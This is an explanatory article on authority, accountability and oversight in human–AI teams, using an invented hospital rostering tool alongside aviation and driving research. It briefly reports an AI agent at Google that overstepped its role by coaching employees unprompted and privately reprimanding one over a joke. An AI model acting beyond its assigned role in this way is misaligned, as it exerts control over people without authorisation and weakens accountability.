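# Authority, accountability and oversight in human–autonomy teams, and AI tools that advise about people in groups

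## What is a human–autonomy team, and what does it mean for an AI to advise?

A human–autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that have distinct roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The term comes from research on aviation, defence and other work in which people share tasks with machines, and many authors now use "human–AI team" to mean much the same thing. Whoever sets up such a team must decide what the AI may do, who may overrule it and who answers for the result. These questions arise even when the AI is only an advisory tool, which produces assessments or recommendations but cannot act on them.

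In an invented example, the manager of a hospital ward draws up shift teams for thirty nurses. The hospital has bought a tool that proposes who should work together and flags pairs of nurses whose working relationship looks strained. The tool sends its output to the manager and cannot change the roster. The manager is the decider, meaning the person or body with the power to accept, change or reject the advice. The nurses are the persons assessed. They did not ask for the advice and may never see it, but because of it a nurse can lose a preferred shift or a reputation for being easy to work with.

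### Automation, autonomy and membership

"Automation" is the older word. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, uses it for a machine that does by itself a job people used to do, which would include payroll software. "Autonomy" is harder to define. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, reserve it for technology that makes decisions independently of human control, copes with situations its designers did not plan for and has some authority to direct its own actions. They describe a pilot who uses an autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, but who would recoil if a drone replaced the human wingman on a dangerous mission. The pilot's life depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases, but the autopilot's behaviour is narrow enough to check, whereas the pilot has to believe that the drone will help when it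 matters. Since both machines run deterministic programs, Lyons and colleagues conclude that the line between automation and autonomy depends on the observer.

*Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* gives the definition of a human–autonomy team that O'Neill and his colleagues used to sort the experimental literature. People and machines must depend on each other in both their activities and their outcomes, and must work together towards a common goal. The people must also recognise each machine as a team member with its own role, so whether a group counts as a team depends partly on how its people see the machines. If the manager and the nurses think of the roster software as part of the office computer, the ward has no human–autonomy team, however capable the software is.

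To apply the definition, O'Neill and colleagues also set a minimum level of independence at step 5 of a ten-step scale, which runs from fully manual work to a machine that acts with no human involvement. *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared conditions below, at and above this minimum in an experiment where one person worked with four software agents to sort objects into friendly, neutral and enemy targets. In the advice condition (step 4), an agent suggested a target type and the participant identified the target. In the consent condition (step 5), the agent marked the target and the participant confirmed or changed the mark. In the veto condition (step 7), the agent's mark was final unless the participant intervened.

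The ward tool sits at step 4, so by this criterion it is not a team member. If the manager had a button that published the tool's roster as soon as she approved it, the same software would qualify. That is a small difference to decide membership, and O'Neill himself lists the adequacy of the cut-off as an open question. The experiments do little to settle it, because they put ad hoc student teams through simulated tasks and did not always establish whether the students saw the machine as a member. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, object that the scale describes what the technology can do and neglects the mutual support that makes a team. They also find the word "autonomy" misleading, since it could refer to the autonomy of the person, the machine, or the relationship between them.

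Researchers have not kept to the strict definition. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) coded 54 experiments that their authors had described as human–AI teaming. The AI advised in 32 and managed others in two, while humans managed in 20 and advised in four. They take the term "advising" from the psychology of work teams, where it means professional help from someone without authority over the person helped. More than half of the experiments therefore involve advice from an AI, so they are relevant to the ward tool whether or not anyone counts it as a team member.

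### Where an advisory tool stops

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree.

| Function | On the ward | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting past rosters, sick leave, shift swaps and incident reports | The tool, and the manager on her rounds |
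| Analysing it | Estimating that two nurses avoid working together | The tool, subject to the manager's own judgement |
| Choosing an action | Settling whether to put them on separate shifts | The tool proposes, the manager decides |
| Carrying it out | Publishing the roster, speaking to the nurses | The manager |

An advisory tool stops partway through the third function. It may rank several rosters or put forward only one, but the choice and everything after it belong to the manager. The tool can still influence that choice, because a manager who looks only at the flagged pairs is relying on it to select which pairs to consider. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can bring new demands for coordination. On the ward, for example, somebody now has to check and explain the flags.

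A system can also take on the fourth function without changing a roster. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an AI agent that their company, Google, placed in the chats and documents of more than 20 of its teams over five months. The agent summarised discussions, filed software bugs and coached employees on how they communicated. In one team it privately messaged someone to object to the language and mood of a sarcastic joke. A ward tool that writes to a nurse about her tone is likewise managing the nurse rather than advising the manager.

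### Who may decide and who must answer

Suppose the tool flags two nurses, and the manager takes one of them off night shifts. The nurse, who was counting on the extra pay from those shifts, complains. Her complaint raises several separate questions, which people usually reduce to who was "responsible".

One is about ability, which means having the skill, information, time and means to do a task. The tool can compare a year of rosters in seconds, but it cannot find out that the two nurses stopped swapping shifts because one of them had started an evening course. Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do or decide. The hospital has given the manager authority over the roster, and the tool authority to read certain records and send her suggestions.

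Responsibility can mean a duty assigned beforehand or a share in causing an outcome. The duties fall on the manager, who must staff the ward safely, and on whoever at the hospital must check the tool's data. The tool is responsible in the second sense because its flag helped to cause the move, and a machine can help to cause an outcome without having any duty.

Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The manager might have to explain hers to a grievance panel that can reverse the move or discipline her. A log of the tool's output could be evidence before the panel, but the panel cannot discipline software. Oversight means watching a system's output with the power to question, correct or stop it. A person can hold that power formally and still be unable to use it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's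 report on military uses of AI, cites a NATO working group's conditions for meaningful human control. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A manager who receives forty flags ten minutes before the shift changes has time to examine almost none of them, even though she may reject any of them.

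### Two kinds of calibration

The word "calibrated" describes two unrelated things in this field. Statistical calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If the tool attaches a probability *p* to each pair of nurses, it is calibrated when, for every value of *p* that it uses,

P(the relationship is strained | stated probability = *p*) = *p*.

If a program is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 pairs it flags at 70 per cent should turn out on inquiry to be strained. But a program can be calibrated and still not help the manager identify which pairs to worry about. If a tenth of all pairs on the ward are strained, for example, a program that gives every pair a probability of 10 per cent is perfectly calibrated.

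In a calibrated role, people give a machine authority according to its measured ability, and change that authority when the measurements change. The hospital might begin by letting the tool warn of understaffed shifts, which it can check against the next week's records. It would allow flags about relationships only after a trial had shown how often they were right. The role can be calibrated even if the tool's stated probabilities are poor. If flags marked "90 per cent" prove right six times in ten, a hospital that knows this can use them only to prompt a conversation.

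Employees in the Google study asked for roughly this arrangement. One compared the agent with a junior colleague, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. Another complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". But the same interviews also show that an agent could be excellent at debugging and hopeless at social norms, a combination people seldom meet in a colleague. Success at one task is then weak evidence of ability at another, and a tool's good record on understaffed shifts doesn't show that it can judge working relationships.

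### Teammate or tool?

Researchers disagree about whether to call such a system a teammate. The case for the word rests on interdependence. The National Academies committee points out that a soldier may rely heavily on a helmet or a map, but neither has capabilities that mesh with the soldier's or any shared understanding of the task. In the committee's view, an AI system with some autonomy can meet those conditions, and it need not work as a human would. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people, trained search dogs and uninhabited aircraft responded in roles that depended on one another. The committee adds that more capable machines need more coordination, which is the subject of research on teams. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also puts interdependence at the centre of its approach to designing machines that work with people.

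On this view, a designer can build for mutual adjustment. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that people must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. The ward manager would need to see which records a flag was based on. She would also need a way to enter the fact about the evening course, so that the next proposal took account of it.

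The best-known dissent came from Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that human teams would reject them. Nass's many earlier experiments had encouraged the opposite view by showing that people respond socially to computers designed to resemble humans. "Simply put, robots fail as teammates," Groom and Nass wrote, a line the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes with approval in *Hitting the Books*. They reasoned that calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect it to fill a human role, and that people react badly when it can't.

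Shneiderman's first objection to calling computers teammates is that they "are never liable or accountable", legally or morally. He approves of the US Air Force renaming its unmanned aircraft "remotely piloted", because the new name makes clear who is responsible. He also thinks the teammate metaphor leads to worse machines. For example, one team designed a rescue robot to describe its video to operators in text messages, when it could have shown them the video.

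Whether a machine can share a goal is harder to assess because, as Hughes and Habli complain, the usual definitions do not explain what sharing one would involve. The ward tool might minimise a score built from sick leave and shift swaps, while the manager wants safe care and fair treatment. The two aims coincide as long as the score tracks what she wants, but the tool cannot detect when it stops doing so. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a joint commitment in which each partner supports the other and gives less weight to personal goals that get in the way. Software has no interests of its own to set aside, so the sceptics are right in this demanding sense. Yet the same paper treats the experience of teaming as a state of the person, which depends on attributing agency to the AI. People can therefore feel that they are in a team with a machine that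 has made no such commitment, which is close to what worries Shneiderman.

The National Academies committee holds that calling a person and an AI system a team does not make them equal in responsibilities or authority, and the literature generally accepts that the human should be in charge. This answers the objection that a teammate must be an equal, but not the complaint about broken promises. One of the committee's own proposals supports that complaint. The committee suggests measuring an AI system's "over-promise rate", the share of relevant situations in which the system falls short of expectations. The rate drops when capability rises or expectations fall, so the label "teammate" increases it by raising expectations without improving capability.

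*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which deals with military systems, proposes a compromise in which human "handlers" view the AI as an agent they work with, whether or not it is one, but carry the responsibility for its mistakes and have a say in its retraining. This assumes that people can view the AI this way and still remember that they are responsible. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of designers and developers, gives some reason to doubt that. When participants treated language models as teammates in reasoning or decision-making, they found it unclear who was responsible for an error, and some delayed or avoided using technically capable systems as a result. They were happier to treat the models as teammates in brainstorming, provided that a person clearly made the final judgement.

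Qadri and colleagues would rather call their agent a new kind of non-human organisational actor than a "tool" or a "teammate", and they want explicit rules about who bears institutional responsibility for what it does. They argue that calling it a tool overlooks how it started things unprompted and exercised a degree of social control over employees. They also argue that calling it a teammate makes accountability less clear, because the usual sanctions work on people who care about their reputation and can feel shame.

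The label matters less for authority than the heated dispute over it suggests. Both camps keep a human in charge, and a manager can't tell from either label whether the tool may read private messages or report a nurse to the personnel office. The hospital has to write those permissions down either way. The label causes harm when nobody has done so and people go by appearances. One Google employee described a "bystander effect" in which the agent responded to requests for help in a group chat and colleagues stayed silent because they assumed someone was dealing with the problem. Another likened the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Qadri and colleagues interviewed only 17 employees, too few to show how common such lapses are, but the mechanism is plausible and could occur on a ward just as easily. "Tool" is the safer word there, because nobody expects a tool to have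 taken on a duty. The research on teams is still useful for designing the tool.

### Two meanings of "people in groups"

An AI that advises on people in groups may advise a group that is making a decision, or advise someone about a group. For example, the ward manager, her deputy and a personnel officer might go through the proposed roster together, or the manager might decide alone, using the tool's output about her nurses. A group making a decision has to combine its members' opinions with the AI's advice and keep track of who is accountable for the outcome. Advice about a group raises other problems, such as whether rosters and sick leave are reliable evidence about a working relationship.

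Experiments have mostly involved neither. Hughes and Habli found that one human working with one AI was by far the most common arrangement, and the tasks were largely games, object classification and simulated rescues. None of the tasks they list involved assessing members of a working group. Applying this research to the ward therefore means extending it from decisions about objects to decisions about colleagues, who react to being watched. Several employees in the Google study felt under surveillance. One felt a need to be "super positive all the time", and some moved sensitive conversations into chats that the agent could not see. If nurses did the same, the tool would lose some of the records it depends on.

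The two meanings can also apply in the same case. When nurses draw up their own roster together, they are both the people deciding and the people being assessed. A tool that flags strained working relationships to a manager will sometimes flag one of the manager's own.

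## How should authority be matched to ability and responsibility?

In 2012 Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who were working on partly automated cars, proposed a rule to keep ability, authority and responsibility consistent with one another. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, and nobody should have more authority than ability. If *r*, *a* and *b* are the shares of a task for which an actor has responsibility, authority and ability, then

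*r* ≤ *a* ≤ *b*.

A person's responsibility, meaning the duty assigned to her beforehand, should not exceed her authority, because it is unfair to blame her for something she had no permission to change. It is also unwise to give an actor more authority than it has the ability to use, because that permits it to do what it will do badly. Ability depends on time as well as skill, so a competent manager can lose some of it during a busy morning.

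The rule sets only upper limits. Even if the tool predicts short-staffed nights better than the manager does, the hospital can refuse to let it change the roster. The rule also allows an arrangement in which nobody is responsible for anything, so Flemisch's group added that whoever exercises more control should carry more responsibility. If a machine exercises the control, the responsibility goes to the people behind it. Their extreme example of bad design is a car that does all the driving while the human keeps all the responsibility.

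### Control, and permission to move it

In this scheme, control is the influence an actor actually has on a situation, whatever its permissions. Authority has two parts. Control authority is permission to exercise control under the present arrangement, and change authority is permission to alter that arrangement by giving one party more control and another less. For example, a co-pilot who is flying the aircraft has control authority, but the captain has the change authority to take over at any time.

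Flemisch's group drew both kinds of authority on a horizontal scale from fully manual to fully automated. One bar shows which divisions of control the human can handle, and a second shows the same for the machine. In one example, the machine can handle the task only if the human supplies at least a fifth of the control, so its bar stops short of the automated end. Small boxes mark the divisions the designers allow, and the one in use has a solid outline. Arrows show change authority. A solid arrow means an actor may switch to another box, and a dashed arrow means it may only propose the switch. The letter C marks where control is meant to lie, and R marks how responsibility is split. A designer can use the diagram to spot authority without ability, where a box extends past the end of a bar, or responsibility that doesn't match control, where the R is far from the C.

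A European research project called HAVEit built the scheme into test vehicles. The driver chose among three degrees of automation, and normally the car could only suggest a change. It could start a change itself in a few listed cases, for example when its sensors were about to fail, when the driver seemed drowsy, or when only emergency braking would prevent a crash. The car handed back control only after it detected signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and pressure on a pedal. If it detected no such signs, it brought itself to a safe stop. The designers wanted to prevent a control deficit, in which the driver believes the car is steering while the car's software registers the driver as steering.

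Change authority also matters on the ward, where the tool only proposes rosters. If someone at the hospital announces that from next month the proposed roster will go out automatically unless the manager objects by noon, that person has turned an advisory tool into one that acts, without changing its code. A hospital that records only who approves the roster leaves out the more important permission, which is the authority to change how rosters are approved.

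### Responsibility without authority

David Woods and Richard Cook, and separately Sidney Dekker, wrote in 2002 about the link between responsibility and authority in work with complex systems. When that link breaks, a person faces a responsibility–authority double bind, in which she must answer for an outcome but lacks the authority to do what she thinks the situation needs. She can then be blamed whatever she does, either for failing to supervise the machine if she lets it run and it errs, or for departing from the procedure if she steps in and things go badly.

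*Measuring human-automation function allocation*, by Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh, presents metrics that cockpit designers can use to measure mismatches between responsibility and authority. Function allocation is the design decision about which person or machine performs each function. The metrics cover eight issues, including these mismatches, workload, incoherent divisions of work, interruptions by the automation and limits on people's freedom to adapt. They are derived from computational models, in which simulated people and automation carry out the tasks, or from observations in simulators and real operations.

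An analyst finds mismatches by looking for functions that the automation performs but whose outcomes a pilot is responsible for. The pilot has to monitor each of these functions, and a list of who does what omits that monitoring. A design can therefore reduce the number of actions a pilot takes and still add to the pilot's work. The number of mismatches means little on its own, because a cockpit in which the pilot did everything by hand would have no mismatches but an intolerable workload. A separate measure is needed for how much the pilot's own input shapes the outcome.

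### Levels, interdependence and meaningful control

The oldest systematic way of dividing work between people and machines is to compare them task by task and give each task to whichever does it better. Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up the best-known comparison in 1951. Later researchers ranked whole systems by their level of automation, using scales such as the ten-step one that O'Neill used to decide which machines count as team members. Such a scale is easy to write into a contract or regulation.

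One objection is that a level combines two things that the Flemisch rule separates. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, distinguishes self-sufficiency, which is how far a machine can manage without help, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside direction. Self-sufficiency is close to ability, and self-directedness is close to authority. A robot that can cross an office unaided may still need permission to set off, and a single number cannot represent both facts. Johnson and his colleagues add that either quality can vary from one task to another.

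A more serious objection for advisory tools is that levels of automation describe what the machine does, on the assumption that its influence rises with its level. This need not be true. A person may question everything a highly automated system does, while procedures may require someone to carry out whatever an alerting system suggests, without using their own judgment. If the hospital expected its manager to act on every flag, the ward tool would in effect run the ward, even though its level of automation would still be low.

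Levels have also been a poor guide to what happens in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a response to the engineer David Kaber, describe a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and observations of real work. They attribute part of this discrepancy to data that nobody collected. Fitts recognised in 1951 that comparing people and machines fairly would require a research programme to measure both, and a review by Price nearly 35 years later still found the methods hard to apply. *Function Allocation* (2025), a review presented at a conference on nuclear plant control, still seeks techniques that give designers more than descriptions of roles.

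Johnson and his colleagues propose coactive design as an alternative, which starts from how the parties depend on each other. They compare playing a piece of music alone with playing it as a duet. Even if the notes are the same, each player in a duet has to listen, adjust and be easy to follow. Similarly, a machine that works with people needs capabilities that it wouldn't need if it worked alone, and those capabilities must match what its partners can do. If one party needs to know another's status, the other must be able to report it. If a person can help a robot find its way, the robot's navigation software must be able to accept the help.

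Johnson and his co-authors, with Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis, later grouped these needs under the headings of observability, predictability and directability. These match Christoffersen and Woods's view that people should be able to see what a machine is doing, foresee what it will do next and redirect it. In coactive design the requirements apply in both directions, so the machine should also be able to follow what the person is doing and adjust. On the ward, predictability would mean that the same evidence produces the same flag next week. These requirements are more useful to a software designer than a level, but they do not determine who is accountable for the roster.

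Meaningful human control addresses that question. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which people worried that machines might kill without anyone being properly responsible. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both how it works and what is morally at stake. The inequality alone permits an arrangement in which nobody is responsible, but the tracing condition rules it out.

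Control in this sense can begin well before the moment of action. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a drunk driver who could not have avoided a crash at the moment it happened, in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. The driver is still to blame because they chose to drink knowing they would drive later. By the same reasoning, a hospital director who installs a tool that no manager has time to check cannot put the whole blame for a bad roster on the manager who approved it.

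Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work on:

- The system has an explicit domain of use, with moral as well as technical limits.
- People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities.
- A person's responsibility is commensurate with her ability and authority to control the system.
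- Every action of the software links back to human decisions, made by people who knew they were responsible for them.

The third property is the Flemisch rule, with the addition that only humans can hold responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues test it on a hiring system, which is more like the ward than any car is. Applicants record answers to set questions on video, and software scores them by relating their facial expressions, wording and tone of voice to traits such as conscientiousness. The employer sets the pass mark and makes the final choice, so humans clearly hold the authority. But nobody explains the scores to the employer, and a manager who only signs off the recommendations has authority without the ability to exercise it. The applicants never see their scores and cannot correct how the system represents them.

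*Human-controllable AI* (2025) connects the third property with accountability after a failure, which is easier to settle when people can prove that they exercised reasonable control at the critical stage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) turns the property into a rule for software teams that accountability should match actual control. It also cites a study by Suryana and colleagues, who interviewed 103 Tesla users and used tracking and tracing to find gaps between expectation and reality and lapses in following the rules for use. The work notes that this method locates failures but does not produce a compliance score.

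The weak point of this approach is that "commensurate" has no unit, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that judging whether a system stays within its moral limits is a matter for deliberation. In one place they state the rule backwards, writing that authority should not be smaller than ability. Taken literally, this would oblige a hospital to give a tool authority over anything it did well. It is probably a slip, since the rest of their argument depends on authority not exceeding ability. Of the three approaches, meaningful human control is still the most useful for assessing an advisory tool, because nearly all such tools are at similar levels and differ mainly in whether the person deciding can really judge the advice.

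### Must the human always have the last word?

A common maxim in automation design is that the human must have final authority over the machine. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic applies a version of this to driving, requiring every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances. HAVEit's designers followed the maxim. Their car took over in an emergency because the driver could not react in time, but the driver could still override it, as the law at the time required. The designers therefore knowingly gave the driver more authority than ability, which compromised their own rule.

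Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that the maxim is sometimes wrong. In their first case the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. It may misjudge the traffic or the driver, and Inagaki and Sheridan assume that these two errors are independent. With quotation marks for what the computer concludes, the chance of preventing an accident is

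with a warning: P("unsafe" | unsafe) × P("no action" | no action) × P(driver reacts | warning)

with automatic braking: P("unsafe" | unsafe) × P("no action" | no action).

The formulas differ only in the last factor, the probability that the driver reacts to the warning in time. This cannot exceed one, so automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. If the computer recognises danger 95 per cent of the time and recognises an inactive driver 98 per cent of the time, automatic braking prevents about 93 per cent of such accidents. If drivers react in time to 70 per cent of warnings, the warning prevents about 65 per cent.

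False alarms are equally frequent under both designs, but they do more harm when the car acts, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more data, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting hurts the warning design more, because it leaves the driver less time to respond.

In their second case, a driver starts to change lanes as a faster car approaches from behind. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents. But the computer has to infer the driver's intention from signs such as glances at the mirror, which is harder than detecting a foot on the brake. If the computer wrongly judges a lane change unsafe, hard protection blocks a safe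 manoeuvre, while soft protection still lets a determined driver complete it.

In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. They suggest designs in which the machine can take authority and the human can take it back.

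The formulas show which design prevents more accidents, and leave open whether it is better overall. That also depends on how often each situation arises and what each mistake costs. Let *u* be the frequency of real danger with an inactive driver, and *s* the frequency of safe situations in which the driver is likewise doing nothing. Let *d* be the chance that the computer recognises danger, *f* the chance that it sees danger where there is none, and *q* the chance that the driver reacts in time to a warning. If an accident costs *L*, a needless intervention *C*ₐ and a needless warning *C*w, then acting is better than warning when

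*u* × *d* × (1 − *q*) × *L* > *s* × *f* × (*C*ₐ − *C*w).

The left side is the loss from accidents that a warning would fail to prevent. The right side is the extra harm that false alarms cause when the machine acts on them. In emergency braking the left side is large, because the driver often has no time to react and the accident may be fatal.

Automatic action is harder to justify for strained relationships between nurses than for an imminent collision. Thirty nurses make 435 pairs. Suppose 44 of those pairs are strained, and the tool detects 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 35 strained pairs and 39 sound ones. If it automatically separated every flagged pair, most of the separations would be mistakes, and each could deprive a nurse of a shift she wanted. The manager also usually has days to respond. If she ignores a warning, the hospital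 can remind her or take the matter to her superior, whereas there is no time for either in the two seconds before a collision. There is also no event like a crash to show afterwards whether the manager or the tool was right.

Inagaki and Sheridan's argument applies to some decisions on the ward, but not to the decision to separate two colleagues. If a night shift starts in an hour and has no qualified nurse, letting the software call the on-call nurse is defensible, because the gap is easy to check, the danger is serious and the manager may be asleep. Letting the software block a roster that breaches a legal rest period can also be sound, provided that the rule is clear and the data are right. A reasonable version of the maxim would leave the final decision to people when they have time to make it and the machine's error would be hard to detect or undo.

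### How European aviation grades authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has put these distinctions into guidance for aviation. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, dated March 2024, grades AI systems by level. At Level 1 the system assists, and the human user makes every decision and carries out every action. Level 1A covers systems that augment the user's capacities, and Level 1B covers those that help the user choose a decision or action. At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions, while the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 3 the system has full authority, either with a human monitoring remotely (3A) or with no user involved (3B). The ward tool would be at Level 1B if it were used in a cockpit.

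EASA distinguishes Level 2 from Level 3 by how much authority the system has. At Level 2 people give part of their authority to the system, but the user "consistently remains accountable". EASA regards accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice, and leaves the consequences of Level 3 for later guidance. By the Flemisch rule, leaving accountability unchanged at Level 2 is sound only if the user's override is usable. A pilot who may override the system but cannot tell in time when to do so is in the same position as the hiring manager who signs off the scores. EASA recognises this danger, and states in a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The pilots' body ECA, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, insists that labelling a system "AI" is no reason to accept less control over it or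 less understanding of it.

EASA's levels form an ordered scale, so the objections to such scales apply to them. The agency meets one objection by adding a separate assurance level, which reflects how much damage a failure could do. The two levels together determine how much evidence a developer must provide. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components, whatever its level of authority. In effect, the agency grades authority on one scale and demands proof of ability on another. A hospital does much the same if it requires a trial of the flags about colleagues but not of the staffing forecasts.

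EASA (2026) has proposed a third issue of the concept paper that extends it to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, it introduces two forms of oversight for systems that people no longer watch continuously. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, so the person's ability to intervene depends on the system detecting its own problems. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system monitors the first, which shifts the question of responsibility to whoever approved the second system.

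EASA is developing binding rules for the lower levels first. In response to the EU's AI Act, it has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these cover Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for each branch of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency as still working towards those branch-specific rules.

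### Permissions on the ward

A hospital can apply the rule by listing who holds each power. The table shows one plausible arrangement for the invented ward. Seeing and suggesting are also kinds of authority, but organisations often forget to assign them.

| | See | Suggest | Decide | Override | Change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Rosters, shift swaps, sick leave, incident reports | Rosters, and flags on pairs of nurses | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
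| Ward manager | Proposed rosters and flags, but not the records behind a flag | Changes to the tool | The roster | Any proposal or flag | Nothing |
| Nurse | Her own shifts, but not flags about her | Swaps and preferences | Nothing | Nothing, but she may file a grievance | Nothing |
| Director of nursing | Monthly summaries | Staffing priorities | Staffing limits | The manager's roster | What the tool may read and flag, and who must respond |
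| Supplier | The model and its input data | Updates | Technical settings | Nothing | The threshold for a flag |

The manager's row shows that she is responsible for the roster, decides it, and can reject anything the tool proposes. These powers may not be enough if the director also requires managers to "resolve" every flag within two weeks. Suppose the tool flags two nurses. If the manager separates them and one files a grievance, the panel will ask for her reasons, and she cannot produce records that she has no permission to see. If she leaves them together and a handover between them goes wrong, the log will show that she had a warning and did nothing. The supplier, who set the threshold that produced the flag, has no duty to either nurse.

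This is a double bind even though she can override the flag, because she cannot find out whether she should. A good manager would talk to both nurses and form her own view if there were only one or two flags, but she would not have time to do this for forty. Each conversation would also tell a pair of colleagues that software had marked them as a problem.

The rule shows that something is wrong, but not how to fix it. The hospital could increase the manager's ability by opening the records to her, but she would then see the nurses' sick leave, which they may have good reason to keep private. It could give her authority to switch off a type of flag that keeps proving wrong, or reduce her responsibility by making the director and the supplier answer for the flags' accuracy. The least intrusive fix is to drop the duty to resolve flags and limit the tool to records she may already see, such as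 rosters and shift swaps. The tool would then miss some strained relationships that sick leave might have revealed, but she could check every remaining flag.

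## When do a human and an AI together decide better than either alone?

A manager who can check every flag must still combine the tool's output and her own opinion into one decision. That decision can be better or worse than either would have made alone, and researchers compare it with both. If the human and AI together do better than the human alone, the AI has augmented the human. If they also do better than the AI alone, the pair shows complementarity, which many authors call synergy. If a tool that is right in 90 per cent of cases raises a manager's accuracy from 60 per cent to 80, it has augmented her, but the hospital would have made fewer mistakes by following the tool every time.

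Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone point out in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) that augmentation can still be the right goal where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. A hospital that would never let software separate two nurses mainly needs to know whether the tool improves the manager's decisions. Comparing the manager's decisions using the tool with the tool's decisions alone shows how much accuracy the hospital loses or gains by keeping her in charge.

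### Three arrangements

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces most ways of joining human and machine predictions to three arrangements. In assistance, the AI advises and the human decides, as when a radiologist consults software about a scan. The ward tool works this way. In combination, the human and the AI each make a prediction and a fixed rule merges the two. Astronomers have identified supernovae this way, by merging volunteers' classifications of images with a neural network's. In delegation, a system sends each case to either the human or the AI. Online platforms do this when software removes obviously prohibited posts and passes ambiguous ones to moderators.

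The formulas are useful even though few hospitals would let one decide a roster. They show what a manager would have to work out in her head to use advice well.

### Combining two predictions by rule

Suppose the tool's model gives a proposed shift team a 0.70 chance of conflict, and its probabilities are statistically calibrated. The hospital also has records of the manager's past predictions. She said "conflict" about 80 per cent of the teams that did run into conflict, and about 30 per cent of those that did not. Gavin Kerrigan and colleagues proposed merging such information with Bayes' rule. If *p* is the model's probability and *s* is what she says, then

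P(conflict | *s*, *p*) = *p* × P(*s* | conflict) ÷ [*p* × P(*s* | conflict) + (1 − *p*) × P(*s* | no conflict)].

If she says "no conflict", the chance falls to

0.70 × 0.20 ÷ (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.14 ÷ 0.35 = 0.40.

If she says "conflict", it rises to

0.70 × 0.80 ÷ (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.56 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.86.

The same figures are easier to follow as counts. Of 100 teams to which the model gives 0.70:

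| | Conflict follows | No conflict follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager says "conflict" | 56 | 9 | 65 |
| Manager says "no conflict" | 14 | 21 | 35 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The rule needs good estimates of her error rates. If the 80 per cent comes from only 20 past conflicts, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to over 90 per cent.

It also requires her opinion to be independent of the model's among teams with the same outcome. She must be as likely to say "conflict" when the model's probability is high as when it is low, both among teams that end in conflict and among teams that do not. This fails if she sees the model's output first. Suppose that she then goes along with the model half the time and thinks for herself the other half. For teams at 0.70, she will say "conflict" in 90 per cent of real conflicts and 65 per cent of other cases. Her "conflict"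 is now weaker evidence and justifies raising the chance only to 0.76, but a hospital that still uses her old error rates will record 0.86, because it counts the model's opinion twice. Her "no conflict" is as strong evidence as before and still lowers the chance to 0.40, because she says it only when she has thought for herself.

The hospital could measure her error rates again with the tool switched on, but those rates would depend on what the screen showed her. It is simpler to have her write down her opinion before she opens the flags.

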